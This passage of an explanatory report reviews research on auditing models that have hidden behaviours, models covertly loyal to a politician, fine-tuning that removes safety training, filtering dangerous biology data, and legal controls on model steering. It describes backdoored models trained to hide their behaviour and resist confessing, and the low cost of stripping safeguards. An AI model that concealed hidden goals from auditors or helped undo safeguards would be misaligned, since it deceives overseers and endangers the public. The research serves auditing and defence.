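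*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such experiments easier to repeat by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

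The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that used only the model's answers. The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, it read summaries that described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic and decided that the model was sycophantic.

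The results depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then been penalised in training for confessing. Feedback-based training also works on examples of behaviour, so models trained this way may be closer to the hardest group, but none of the 56 models learned its behaviour from a reward model. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

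Lamerton and Roger built models that were covertly loyal to a politician. Testers who didn't know which politician it was missed the bias when they questioned the models. Checking the training data worked better, as it flagged suspicious examples.

Together, these experiments support inspecting the training data more strongly than questioning the model. A developer that suspects a supplier or an employee can do this itself. An outside auditor can do it only if the developer hands over the data, and an owner who has deliberately steered a model has good reason to refuse.

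### What a developer can control after release

Once a model is finished, other people may train it further. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor how customers use the model, block them, or withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can at most make removing them more burdensome.

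Customers can further train some closed-weight models, because developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model on them without handing over the weights. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service removed much of its safety training for less than 20 cents. Developers can screen the uploaded data and test the resulting model, but researchers have since got harmful training past such checks. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the developer can still see who the customer is and close the account.

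Developers have begun to choose in advance who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the most powerful cyber tools of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. Vetting establishes who is asking and whether they have a legitimate job to do, which raters can't tell from a request's wording. But it hurts defenders who haven't been vetted when an emergency starts, or who are too small for anyone to vet. It also can't stop a state that trains its own model, and there is little public evidence on how often it admits the wrong people.

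### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology.

1. A program searched every training document for terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
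2. In the milder version of the filter, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training data and let the harmless ones back in. Experts had labelled some of the examples that taught it the difference.
3. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which came to about 8% of the main training set.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. Their general abilities didn't suffer.

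Next, the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted well, lasting more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after the main training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those added safeguards, but it did not bring back the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

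A well-funded actor can easily run ten thousand steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so at the $2 per processor hour used earlier, the 34 hours would cost about $70. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. The collection of texts and tests they used had cost its makers over $200,000, and it is a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material. If they are right, the shortage of experts helps defenders here, because the attacker has to pay someone to write down what the filter removed.

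A filtered model could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The experiments also covered only one subject and small models without chat training, and they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which is very different from carrying out an attack.

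Filtering also seems to limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data, but this didn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure but can be rude or comply with a harmful request without them. By the same reasoning, filtering wouldn't stop anyone from training a model to favour a politician or a product.

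Whether filtering training data can work in computer security is an open question. Casper and colleagues (2026) point out that offensive hacking and defensive security are closely intertwined. A model trained without material on exploits would be a poor attacker, and probably a poor code reviewer too. They also report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

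### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating feedback directly. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, their data and what the model is designed to optimise for, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026. A regulator could use these duties to ask how a company instructed its raters, but the public has no right to see the documents.

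The Act is weaker on people who modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, the modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5%, so a company could repeat it six times on the same model and stay below the threshold. Removing refusals or adding a political preference takes far less computing.

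US state laws have a narrower purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. It also protects employees who report such dangers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws could cover malicious fine-tuning by a large developer's own staff if it created a risk of mass casualties, but they wouldn't cover a hidden preference for a sponsor's products, which isn't a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

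The newest commitment is also the easiest to abandon, because it is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor with a broad brief could ask to see rater guidelines and reward data, but a company that refused would break no law.

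### When the owner or the state does the steering

Most of these protections assume that the owner wants an honest model. If a rater, supplier or customer tries to distort the feedback, the owner has reasons to stop them and several tools for doing so, though none is dependable. But the owner also approves the guidelines, employs the reviewers, decides what auditors may see and holds the weights, so these tools offer little protection when the owner is the one distorting the feedback.

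The remaining checks come from people and organisations that the owner doesn't fully control. Employees can refuse instructions, or they can talk to the press, which is how the public learned what xAI had told Grok's raters. Researchers can put the same questions to several models and compare the answers without the company's permission, as they did with Grok and with Chinese models. Both methods tend to work only after the model is in use. Researchers also need some idea of what to ask, so comparison is better at finding a broad political slant than a preference that appears only in rare circumstances.

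A state has even fewer obstacles, because it can change the law or exempt itself. China's labelling rules require political steering. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American accord depends on an administration that has issued its own order on the political content of models. A company can sometimes refuse a government, as Anthropic did over military uses of Claude, but Anthropic lost federal business in that dispute, and a company in a country without independent courts might lose much more.

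Keeping a model's weights private does the most to stop outsiders from making it harmful, but it also keeps them from undoing steering by its owner or a state. Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek R1 to remove its censorship only because DeepSeek had published the weights. Without them, Perplexity could still have documented the censorship.
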